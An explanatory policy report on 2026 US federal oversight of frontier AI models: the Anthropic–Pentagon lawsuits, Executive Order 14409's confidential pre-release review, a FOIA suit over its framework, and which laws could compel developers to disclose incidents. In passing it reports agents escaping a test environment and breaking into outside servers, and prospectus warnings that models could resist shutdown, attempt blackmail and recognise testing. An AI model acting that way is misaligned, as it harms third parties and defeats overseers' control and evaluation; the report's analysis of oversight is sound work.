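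The China argument also supports publication in some cases. To defend themselves against a Chinese equivalent of a model, American hospitals and utilities need to know what the model can do. A rival might learn something from published test scores, but developers already publish many such scores in their system cards.

The administration has not left the industry alone, either. Kupor said in the same interview that developers must test their products before release and notify the government when problems arise. Still, officials' own words support this explanation more than any other, and the cancelled May order is a case where the policy stopped a specific federal measure.

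### The government as customer, opponent and critic

The government that might assess Anthropic's models also buys them, and it has fought the company in two courts since March 2026. An official who comments on a model may therefore affect a contract or a lawsuit.

Defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI would make possible.

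On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and indispensable to it.

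Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do any business with it. On 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national security system. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), is wider and covers "any person" who might sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. On 9 March Anthropic challenged the designation under the first statute before a federal judge in San Francisco, and the designation under FASCSA in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

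Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction in San Francisco on 26 March that temporarily blocked the government-wide ban and the designation before her. The *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* notes that the ban would have stopped even the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website. Lin found nothing in the statute to support the "Orwellian notion" that a company becomes a potential saboteur by disagreeing with the government, according to The Decoder's *Federal judge blocks Trump's ban on Anthropic AI models*.

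On 8 April, the day after Anthropic announced Mythos, the appeals court refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reprints part of the order. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed one company's financial losses against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during an active conflict. The Pentagon could therefore keep Anthropic out of its contracts while other parts of the government were asking to use Mythos.

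In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, had denied it a hearing beforehand and had misused the first statute. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memo, written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The day after the formal designation, Emil Michael, the official who wrote the memo, had emailed Anthropic's chief executive about a possible contract, saying "I think we are very close here". Lin made the injunction permanent but left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

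A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority considered training Claude to refuse certain tasks to be "manipulating" it, whatever the company's motive. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract terms, not Anthropic's public advocacy. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now label any contractor a supply chain risk for enforcing lawful restrictions that officials disliked.

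The two rulings are compatible because they apply different statutes. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, and its decision does not bar Anthropic from the government as a whole, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But defence contractors must still follow the FASCSA restrictions, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive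 since 2018.

The litigation shows that public comments can hurt the government in court. Lin's August ruling repeated the White House's description of its April talks with Anthropic as "productive and constructive", and treated the government's work with the company on Mythos as a reason to doubt that officials feared sabotage. Publicly praising Mythos would have weakened the government's case, while calling it dangerous might have looked vindictive. Government lawyers therefore had a reason to prefer silence, although there is no evidence that they advised it.

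Developers may also publish fewer warnings about their models if they expect opponents to cite them in court. Foretek (2026) reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that in November a think tank aligned with Trump urged the full court not to rehear the case, citing Anthropic's own statements about the threats that frontier models pose. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that the designation could also discourage developers from building in safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

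The dispute with Anthropic cannot explain federal silence in general. The government reviewed OpenAI's Astra under the same confidential framework, although OpenAI had a deal with the Pentagon and was not suing it. The lawsuits also did not stop officials from attacking Anthropic in public. But the dispute does damage the credibility of anything the government might say, because readers could attribute a finding of danger to spite and a favourable finding to the government's wish to use the model.

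### Fear of moving markets or alerting attackers

A public warning can cause some of the harm it describes. If the Federal Reserve announced that a new model might be able to break into payment systems, customers might move their money and attackers would learn where to look. That may be why the Treasury and the Fed warned the banks about Mythos in private, but the press accounts of the meeting quote no official saying so.

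Keeping the meeting secret did little to protect the markets, because news of it soon leaked. An emergency summons that nobody will explain may frighten people more than a measured statement would.

The worry about attackers is better supported, because almost all the flaws Mythos had found were still unpatched when Anthropic announced the model.

### When silence is justified, and for how long

The best argument for official silence is that those flaws are still unpatched. Security researchers commonly tell a software maker about a flaw in private, give it time to write a fix and only then publish the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws, normally allows 90 days. An agency that named the affected products before a fix was ready would help attackers, and a skilled attacker can work out which program to examine from even a vague hint. Agencies may also need time to get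 the facts right, since a hasty finding that a model was harmless could do as much damage as a false alarm.

These are reasons to withhold particular details for a while, but not to withhold everything. The British assessment of Mythos alerted companies with weak defences without revealing to attackers any unpatched flaw in real software.

A delay also needs an end date, because the reason for it weakens as software makers issue fixes. Without a date, no official has to check whether the reason still holds, and the assessment may become outdated, as Britain's first one did within a month.

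The SEC already applies such a limit when public companies must disclose cybersecurity incidents. If a disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, the attorney general can delay it for up to 30 days, then for another 30, and in extraordinary cases for a further 60. Any delay beyond that needs the SEC's approval. The attorney general must put the decision in writing and reconsider it when each period ends.

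A rigid deadline could be dangerous when a model finds thousands of flaws at once. Volunteers maintain some of the affected software, and hospitals and factories may be unable to update old equipment quickly. An agency could publish its overall assessment early and withhold the details of each flaw until a fix is available. If it needed more time, it could publicly explain why and set a new date.

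The delay in publishing the voluntary testing framework is harder to defend. The White House had finished it by the beginning of August, and in September CBS News found no indication of when it would be released. It was still unpublished in December. The framework is a procedure for reviewing models, so officials have no patch to wait for, and they could remove any passages that would help an adversary and publish the rest.

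## What do the voluntary federal arrangements require, and what do they keep secret?

Anyone can read Executive Order 14409, which set up the federal review of frontier models, and the White House Accord, in which six companies promised to let outsiders audit their safety work. But the framework that governs the review is secret, and the public knows about it only from the order, leaks to the press and a lawsuit over the government's refusal to release it.

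### The text of Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its opening section, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), credits American success in AI partly to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Much of the rest is about defending computer systems. For example, CISA had 30 days to issue directives and guidance to help local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and utilities obtain security tools, including the most capable AI models "where appropriate". The order therefore treats such models as a possible defence as well as a threat.

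Section 3 sets up the review. The Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, or standard test, of models' "advanced cyber capabilities", with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order does not define the term any further. The benchmark measures only hacking ability, so being able to help somebody design a biological weapon would not make a model covered.

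Under the order, a developer may "engage the Federal Government" to find out whether a model under development is covered, but it does not have to. Breaking Defense's statement that companies cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight therefore does not hold for unreleased models. It is true of the threshold, which the NSA sets whether or not companies cooperate, and the agency can presumably test any model already on sale.

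A developer with a covered model can then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". These are outside organisations, such as infrastructure companies, that get the model early to strengthen their defences. The developer and the government choose them together. The order sets no interval between release to partners and release to the public, so the whole delay could be longer than the 30 days before publication that press accounts often describe. The government's own access could be much shorter than 30 days. According to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*, a draft had provided for up to 90 days before public release, and industry representatives had argued that this would slow their products down.

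The order doesn't specify what happens next if the review finds something alarming. It gives officials no new power to delay the release, and neither they nor the developer must tell the public. The government shares its benchmark assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". Its access to a model is also subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements.

Section 3 says that nothing in it authorises a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement, because the order cites no statute that would allow it. The disclaimer covers only Section 3, so it does not limit powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, against two Anthropic models.

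The Congressional Research Service said the review could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short. It also warned that a government collection of sensitive details about models could attract attackers, which is a fair reason to guard those details. Earlier agreements that gave NIST access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models did not provide for public transparency about the tests either.

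### The clearinghouse for software flaws

A separate part of the order gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for the software flaws that AI models find, with AI companies and infrastructure operators joining voluntarily. The clearinghouse is to coordinate the search for flaws, confirm that they are real, and decide which to fix first. This addresses the backlog of unpatched flaws that Mythos had exposed in April.

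The White House announced the clearinghouse on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE and said it was already receiving reports of flaws from several industries. It did not say which companies had joined, on what terms or under what legal authority, according to the *Complaint* (2026) that the non-profit Protect Democracy filed in its suit for government records.

GOLD EAGLE also depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share information about threats. The act lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress has since extended it only for short periods, most recently to 30 September 2026. A senior official said at GOLD EAGLE's launch that without another extension "this effort is fundamentally challenged". In August the Senate voted to extend the act to 11 December. Funding is also uncertain, because the Congressional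 Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget.

### What is known about the framework

The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August. Two days later an unnamed White House official confirmed its completion to reporters but would not describe the framework. The official said the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" material to everybody merely because it was unclassified, a remark that became important in the lawsuit.

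Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) collects press reports based on accounts from people briefed on White House meetings. According to these reports, a covered model is closed, meaning outsiders cannot download it, and has advanced capabilities that could put national security at risk. The framework apparently does not define these standards clearly. The description sounds broader than the order's test of hacking ability, but without the framework's text, outsiders cannot tell whether officials review other dangers.

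During the 30-day review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logs access to it. Several parts of the administration would conduct the review, with no single agency in charge. The company's own employees would reportedly have restricted access to the model. If that is accurate, the restriction may be the framework's most demanding term, because developers normally use a new model internally before they release it. A month of restricted access would interrupt that work and could make it harder for the company to investigate problems.

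The framework reportedly leaves out open models, which anyone can download, and places no limits on them after release. This is a large gap because a developer can withdraw a closed model from customers but cannot recall copies of an open one. The framework could also treat an open model and a closed model differently even if both were equally able to break into a bank.

The White House has not named the participants, and neither it nor the companies have to publish names or test results. It met selected companies on 4 August to go through the framework, and OpenAI has said that it submitted its Astra model. In October, Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to the American public too, because Britain's AI Security Institute supplied the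 best public test of Mythos. If the framework stopped developers from giving the institute early access, Americans could lose a source of information for which their own government has not provided a substitute.

### Whether a developer can refuse

Two think tanks with very different politics concluded that the review was voluntary only in name. *What Should Be Done*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation on 26 June 2026, called it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, made the same charge after the administration finished the framework in August.

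The best test of their argument is OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series, which includes the model GPT-5.6 Sol. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed leaks that it would at first offer the series only to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reported that OpenAI restricted access under pressure from the administration. The government published no order requiring the restriction.

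The timing supports the critics. Two weeks earlier, the Commerce Department's export controls had led Anthropic to suspend its two newest models worldwide. The department did not fully lift those controls until 30 June, four days after OpenAI's announcement. Any company in OpenAI's position would have had to consider that refusing might bring the same controls.

However, this doesn't prove that OpenAI had no choice. There is no public evidence that officials threatened it, and the restriction applied only to the initial release. A developer may also have its own reasons to limit a model with strong hacking skills, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April. The preview came five weeks before the framework was complete, so it is better evidence of informal pressure in June than of what the framework requires now.

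According to records that surfaced in the lawsuit, the government has 28 messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The first is dated the day before OpenAI confirmed its limited preview. It may concern GPT-5.6 or Anthropic's Mythos 5, which the government allowed back for selected partners before it lifted the controls. In either case, officials were clearing partners before the framework was finished. The government says it is withholding the messages because the names come from confidential customer lists. This suggests that companies proposed customers and officials approved them, which would give the government considerable influence over a model even if the developer joined by choice.

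Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a wider pattern of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Government requests of this kind are hard to challenge in court. Just Security expects judges to block any compulsory permit system that no statute authorizes, but they can do so only if somebody sues, and a company that quietly complies leaves them nothing to review. If a developer declined the review and released its model anyway, the government's response would settle much of the argument over whether the review is voluntary.

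### The suit for the framework

On 7 August Protect Democracy sent requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to federal records unless one of nine exemptions applies. The requests went to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. In its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026), the organisation asked first for the complete text of the framework. It also asked which companies were taking part in it and in GOLD EAGLE, and what legal authority each programme had.

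An agency normally has 20 working days to respond, but only ten calendar days to decide whether to handle an urgent request faster. The cyber director's office replied on the tenth day that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". The science office wanted the request sent another way. The other two agencies did not acknowledge it in time.

Protect Democracy sued all four on 1 September, before the 20 days had run out, so the suit was at first about speed. It asked a federal court in Washington to order the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and produce the records by the end of the month. Protect Democracy argued that the records would be of little use later. Congress was about to decide whether to extend the information-sharing law, California legislators faced votes on AI standards without having seen the federal framework, and new models were already going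 through the review. Protect Democracy also cited cases in which courts had ordered fast disclosure. One concerned records on the legal justification for warrantless wiretapping, which Congress was holding hearings on at the time.

TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports the White House's position that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information. In its complaint, Protect Democracy sought only the procedure, the terms and the names. It did not seek the classified benchmark and thresholds.

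In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request. It still wanted the framework, the legal authority, the trusted partners' names and any terms for joining GOLD EAGLE that the government had given AI companies. It no longer asked for a list of the developers taking part, so even if the government released everything requested, the records might not name them all.

The agencies answered on 30 October, a month after the date Protect Democracy had sought. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026), they found 30 records totalling 60 pages, withheld every page, and said they could not reasonably separate out any part for release. The letter came with a Vaughn index, which describes each withheld record and the reason for withholding it.

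| Withheld record | Pages | Date | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July 2026 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authority | 7 | 24 May 2026 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The government offered the May draft as its record of the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE, although the draft is older than either programme. The index lists no later legal analysis, though one may exist. The agencies may not need much authority to invite companies to cooperate, but they would need more to force them to take part. The index also lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. Either the companies joined without written terms of the kind requested, or the search did not find them.

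### What the exemptions would have to protect

The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado set out the usual rules in another FOIA case: the agency must justify each exemption it claims, the judge considers the matter afresh, and courts read the exemptions narrowly. In practice, judges tend to defer to officials about national security, so the government may find it easier to withhold records than these rules suggest.

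Exemption 1 covers information that officials have properly classified to protect national defence or foreign policy. The agencies told Protect Democracy that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". But the White House official's remark in August implied that the framework was unclassified, and Executive Order 14409 describes only the benchmarking process as classified. The official may have been speaking imprecisely, or the government may have classified some of the document later. If only some passages are classified, the agencies would need to explain why they can't remove those and release the rest. A description of how to get around a model's safeguards would clearly be sensitive, but it is harder to see how an adversary would benefit from learning that the review lasts up to 30 days, which the public order already states.

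Exemption 3 protects information that another statute shields from disclosure. The U.S. Department of Justice lists statutes that courts have accepted for this purpose, including one that covers certain guidance on labour relations. Here the agencies rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which also supports GOLD EAGLE. Its secrecy provisions protect "cyber threat indicators", such as details of a software flaw, and "defensive measures" that companies and the government share with each other. A report of an unpatched flaw would easily qualify. The framework would qualify only if a court accepted that a procedure for reviewing models is a defensive measure. A list of customers seems even further from the law's purpose, though the government could argue that naming the organisations with early access would show attackers whom to target.

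Exemption 5 protects internal government documents that would be privileged in a lawsuit. The agencies claim three privileges under it, covering the advice and debate that precede a decision, communications between government lawyers and the officials they advise, and presidential communications. The draft order is a natural candidate for this exemption because it predates the final order and reportedly includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel.

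The first two privileges fit the finished framework much less well. Courts generally distinguish advice given before a decision from the resulting policy, and agencies usually cannot withhold a policy as internal debate once they are applying it. Protect Democracy also says that officials have shared the framework with selected AI companies, which would make it difficult to describe as internal. The privilege for presidential communications can cover final documents, so it may be the government's best argument under this exemption. But that privilege exists to help presidents get candid advice, and a seven-page framework for companies to follow doesn't look much like advice.

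The agencies also claim Exemption 4 for the trusted partners' names. This exemption covers confidential commercial information that the government gets from outside, and customer lists are a standard example. It is probably the agencies' strongest ground for withholding the names, but it would not obviously cover the criteria officials used to approve the partners, which could be disclosed without identifying a company's customers.

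Bot Mutiny, writing on 6 November, had found no court ruling on any of these claims.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

The one-page Accord of 29 September covers how a company manages safety in general, whereas the framework covers one model at a time, shortly before release. The Accord's six signatories accepted internal controls and outside audits, but no duty to tell regulators the results.

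Under the dates agreed on 3 December, the companies have until 31 December 2026 to hire their auditors. Board review and minimum standards are due by 31 January 2027, so a company may have to choose its auditor a month before it knows the standards. Auditors could work to different standards at first, which would make their findings hard to compare.

A company faces no penalty for missing a date or failing an audit. Breaking its commitments might embarrass the company or anger the White House, but only if the breach became known.

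The reported terms do not require anyone to publish an audit result, so the public may not find out what an audit concluded. A company could announce a favourable audit and keep an unfavourable one to itself. Securities law protects investors better by requiring listed companies to publish the auditor's opinion on their accounts, whether it is good or bad. No federal statute requires companies to publish the results of AI safety audits.

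The SI Force oversees the companies' progress and can press them to meet their deadlines, but it cannot fine them. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, helps run the task force's working group on the Accord, and his office is also the lead defendant in the suit over the framework.

The task force has 120 days to produce a report. If the 120 days began with Trump's announcement on 4 October, they end on 1 February 2027, the day after the Accord's second deadline.

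## Which federal powers could make a developer hand over information?

The voluntary review gives the government only what a developer agrees to show it. If a developer declined to take part, or officials doubted what it told them, the government could still get information through six other routes: the Defense Production Act, the Federal Trade Commission's investigative powers, securities law, the law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, congressional subpoenas and the terms of federal contracts. None of these was designed for frontier models, so each covers only some of the facts.

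One example shows where they differ. A developer is testing how well an agent can hack. The agent gets out of the test environment and breaks into an unrelated company's servers, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The developer finds out a few days later.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to ensure industry could supply the military. Section 705, which appears in the U.S. Code under the title *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*, lets the president demand information from "any person" by regulation, subpoena "or otherwise". Officials can require reports, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. A 2003 amendment confirmed that they can also use the power to study whether American industry can support national defence. Presidents have delegated the power to the Commerce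 Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses it to survey industries.

The section sets no minimum notice period, so BIS could in principle give the developer in the example only days to provide an account. If the company defied a subpoena, a federal court could order it to comply and punish a further refusal as contempt. Anyone who wilfully fails to provide required information also faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier developer, but the risk of prison would matter to its executives.

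The information must be "necessary or appropriate" to carrying out the Act, although the president has discretion to decide what qualifies. The president must also issue regulations ensuring that officials define the purpose of an inquiry beforehand and that no federal or other responsible agency already has adequate data. If the NSA already held adequate test results for a model under the voluntary framework, its developer could therefore argue that BIS had no right to demand them again, an argument unavailable to a developer that had refused to take part.

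Congress renews most of the Act for limited periods, but section 705 provides that it stays available for two years after the Act lapses. The government still surveys industries in this way. In November 2026, according to Newsroom America, BIS and the Pentagon announced a survey of about 500 manufacturing organisations to find out what was holding back industrial 3D printing.

### The reporting scheme of 2023 to 2025

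The federal government has already used section 705 on AI developers. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which told the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards to block dangerous uses.

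Companies had to describe their training plans and how they protected the training process from attack. They had to report who held each model's weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model) and how they kept those weights secure. They also had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model misbehave or reveal dangerous abilities. Anyone who acquired a very large computing cluster had to report its location and processing power.

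BIS began with a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), that would have applied to two activities:

- a training run using more than 10²⁶ computing operations;
- acquiring or building a cluster that could theoretically perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second, with connections between its machines faster than 300 gigabits a second.

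A cluster at the second threshold would reach the first in under 12 days if it ran at its full theoretical speed. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds.

Companies would have had to notify BIS on the 15th of January, April, July and October of any such activity planned for the next six months. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an inadequate answer and seven days to clarify one. A company that stopped training large models would have had to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop filing.

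The duty began when a company planned to train a model, so it would have covered models used internally or never released. BIS wanted red-team results on four dangers: helping people without state backing make biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. If the rule had been in force in April 2026 and Mythos had exceeded the computing threshold, BIS could have required Anthropic's results on the model's hacking ability, and the government would not have had to rely on Anthropic's voluntary briefings.

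The scheme would have worked less well for the attack in the example, because a break-in did not itself trigger a notice. BIS would have had to ask about it under a general heading covering safety, reliability and risks to national security. If BIS sent its questions on 15 July, the answers would be due on 14 August. If it waited for the October notice, they might not arrive until mid-November. A separate subpoena could have been much quicker, but BIS would have needed to know already that something had happened.

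President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, before BIS had made the rule final. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* argues that the new administration discarded a tool designed to reveal the kinds of risk that alarmed it after Mythos. Revoking the order did not change section 705, so a president could restore the reporting scheme without asking Congress, provided the courts agreed that the section authorizes it.

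### Whether section 705 covers AI safety

BIS based its case on the armed forces' growing dependence on AI. Manufacturers were already using AI models in aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and cybersecurity software. BIS argued that the government needed to know which companies could supply advanced models, whether those models were reliable enough for military use and whether an enemy could steal or sabotage them. The government also needed to prepare defence companies for adversaries who used such models as weapons. The Act's definition of national defence supports this argument because it includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.

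Critics object that a law about military supply was becoming a law about product safety. In *The Defense Production Act*, Grabow (2026) argues that administrations of both parties have turned the Act into a general tool of economic intervention by repeatedly widening the definition of national defence. He is mainly concerned with subsidies to favoured industries, but the objection also applies to reporting. If the Act covers every technology that soldiers might use, few large companies would fall outside it.

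The case for a single survey of AI developers is strong, because the 2003 amendment specifically allows studies of industry, and studying an industry requires asking it for facts. A permanent duty to report safety tests every quarter is easier to challenge, because it resembles continuous supervision. Opponents could also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which the Supreme Court expects clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a matter of vast economic and political significance. But BIS estimated that all the companies together would spend 5,000 hours a year answering, a small burden for some of the richest businesses in the world, and the rule gave BIS no power to stop a model. No court ruled on the question before the scheme ended.

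Omaar (2024) raised a different objection in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, opposing the use of computing thresholds to decide who had to report. However, section 705 does not mention computing power, so BIS could choose another test without new legislation.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC has two main ways to demand information. Under section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, it can order companies to file special reports about their business, conduct, practices and management, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. If it is investigating a possible violation, it can instead issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena and can require documents, written answers and testimony. It can send these demands to witnesses as well as suspects.

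Neither the FTC's orders to answer questions nor its civil investigative demands are especially fast. In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, to answer questions about partnerships between AI developers and the big cloud providers. It gave them 45 days and published a staff report a year later. A company that receives a civil investigative demand can ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow it, and if the company still refuses to comply, the FTC has to go to court to enforce it.

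On 30 September 2026 a senior official confirmed that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI laboratories to find out what dangers their technology poses to consumers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* says the inquiry began in the summer. NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs* adds that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, opened it before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. The government therefore investigated AI safety for weeks without the public knowing.

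The FTC was expected to issue formal demands, seek testimony from executives, and examine METR, a research group that tests frontier models and may hold evidence that the companies have not published. However, an official told ABC News only that the agency "could" issue such demands, so it may not have used its compulsory powers by then (The Pulse of NH, *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). The FTC had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, 2026).

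The FTC's route comes closest of the six to fitting the example. The commission can question the developer itself about how it contained the agent, what went wrong and what it had promised customers. If the company had advertised secure testing while knowing that its agents kept escaping, that could be deception. But the developer has no duty to report the attack to the FTC unprompted, so the commission must hear of it from somebody else and then connect it to an unfair or deceptive practice.

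### Securities law and the victim's systems

The SEC's four-business-day rule did not cover Anthropic when Merken and Scarcella described it in September 2026. It has applied to the company since 19 November, when Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). Meta, Alphabet (which owns Google) and SpaceX (which owns xAI) are also listed. There is no sign that OpenAI had listed its shares by early December.

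Listed companies use Form 8-K to announce important events between their regular reports. Under Item 1.05 of the form, a company must decide "without unreasonable delay" whether a cybersecurity incident is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important.

The rule would still do little in the example because the SEC defines an incident as an unauthorised event "on or conducted through" the company's information systems that jeopardises those systems or the information on them. The agent launched its attack through the developer's systems, but the servers it put at risk belonged to somebody else. The victim must file the form if it is a listed company and the damage is material, but a private company, as Hugging Face was in July, has no such duty.

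A listed developer might have to file if the agent damaged the company's systems while escaping, for instance by stealing passwords or disabling security controls. The definition covers systems a company uses as well as those it owns, so a rented cloud server would count. The harm must also matter to investors, so a company worth more than a trillion dollars could suffer an alarming breach of its test environment and reasonably decide that the cost was too small to report.

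The risk factors section of a share prospectus describes what could go wrong with the business, and it can cover dangers that have not yet caused harm. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft to the SEC on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026) and published its prospectus on 26 October. Risks take up 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic warns in it that models could "resist shutdown", gain access to other people's systems or attempt blackmail to keep themselves running. It also warns of possible progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports.

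Anthropic's prospectus is unusually frank in places. In a draft that Reuters saw before publication, the company conceded that models can recognise when it is testing them, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. Regulators and customers who rely on the company's test results ought to know about this limitation. However, the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the prospectus downplayed the danger "quite a lot" by treating the problem of controlling models as an ordinary business difficulty.

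Both descriptions are fair, because a prospectus is about threats to the investment. Anthropic had to explain how a dangerous model could hurt its business, but not what each model scored in a hacking test or what happened hour by hour in a break-in. Investors and the public can have opposite interests, because a model that is exceptionally good at finding software flaws is both a valuable product and a danger to other people.

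Vague risk disclosures can expose a company to investor lawsuits. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed investors to pursue a claim that Alphabet, Google's parent, had misled them by reporting no material change in its risks after it discovered a serious privacy flaw. A developer that described escapes as merely possible after several had occurred could face a similar claim. Anthropic avoided the most obvious version of this problem by citing the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

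### The critical-infrastructure reporting law

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act in 2022. It will require organisations in fields such as energy, health care, finance and information technology to tell CISA about a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and about a ransom payment within 24 hours. If an organisation fails to report, CISA can request the information, then issue a subpoena and, if necessary, ask the Justice Department to take the organisation to court.

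Nobody has to report under the Act until a final rule is in force. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover more than 300,000 organisations. The agency missed Congress's October 2025 deadline for the final rule and then aimed for May 2026. It had still not issued the rule at the start of 2026.

A large AI developer could well be a covered organisation under the proposal, since information technology is a listed sector and generally only its smaller companies would be exempt. But the Act applies to incidents that an organisation experiences. In the example, the company whose servers the agent entered experienced the incident, so it would have to report if it was covered and the harm was substantial. The developer would have to report only if it had suffered a substantial incident of its own.

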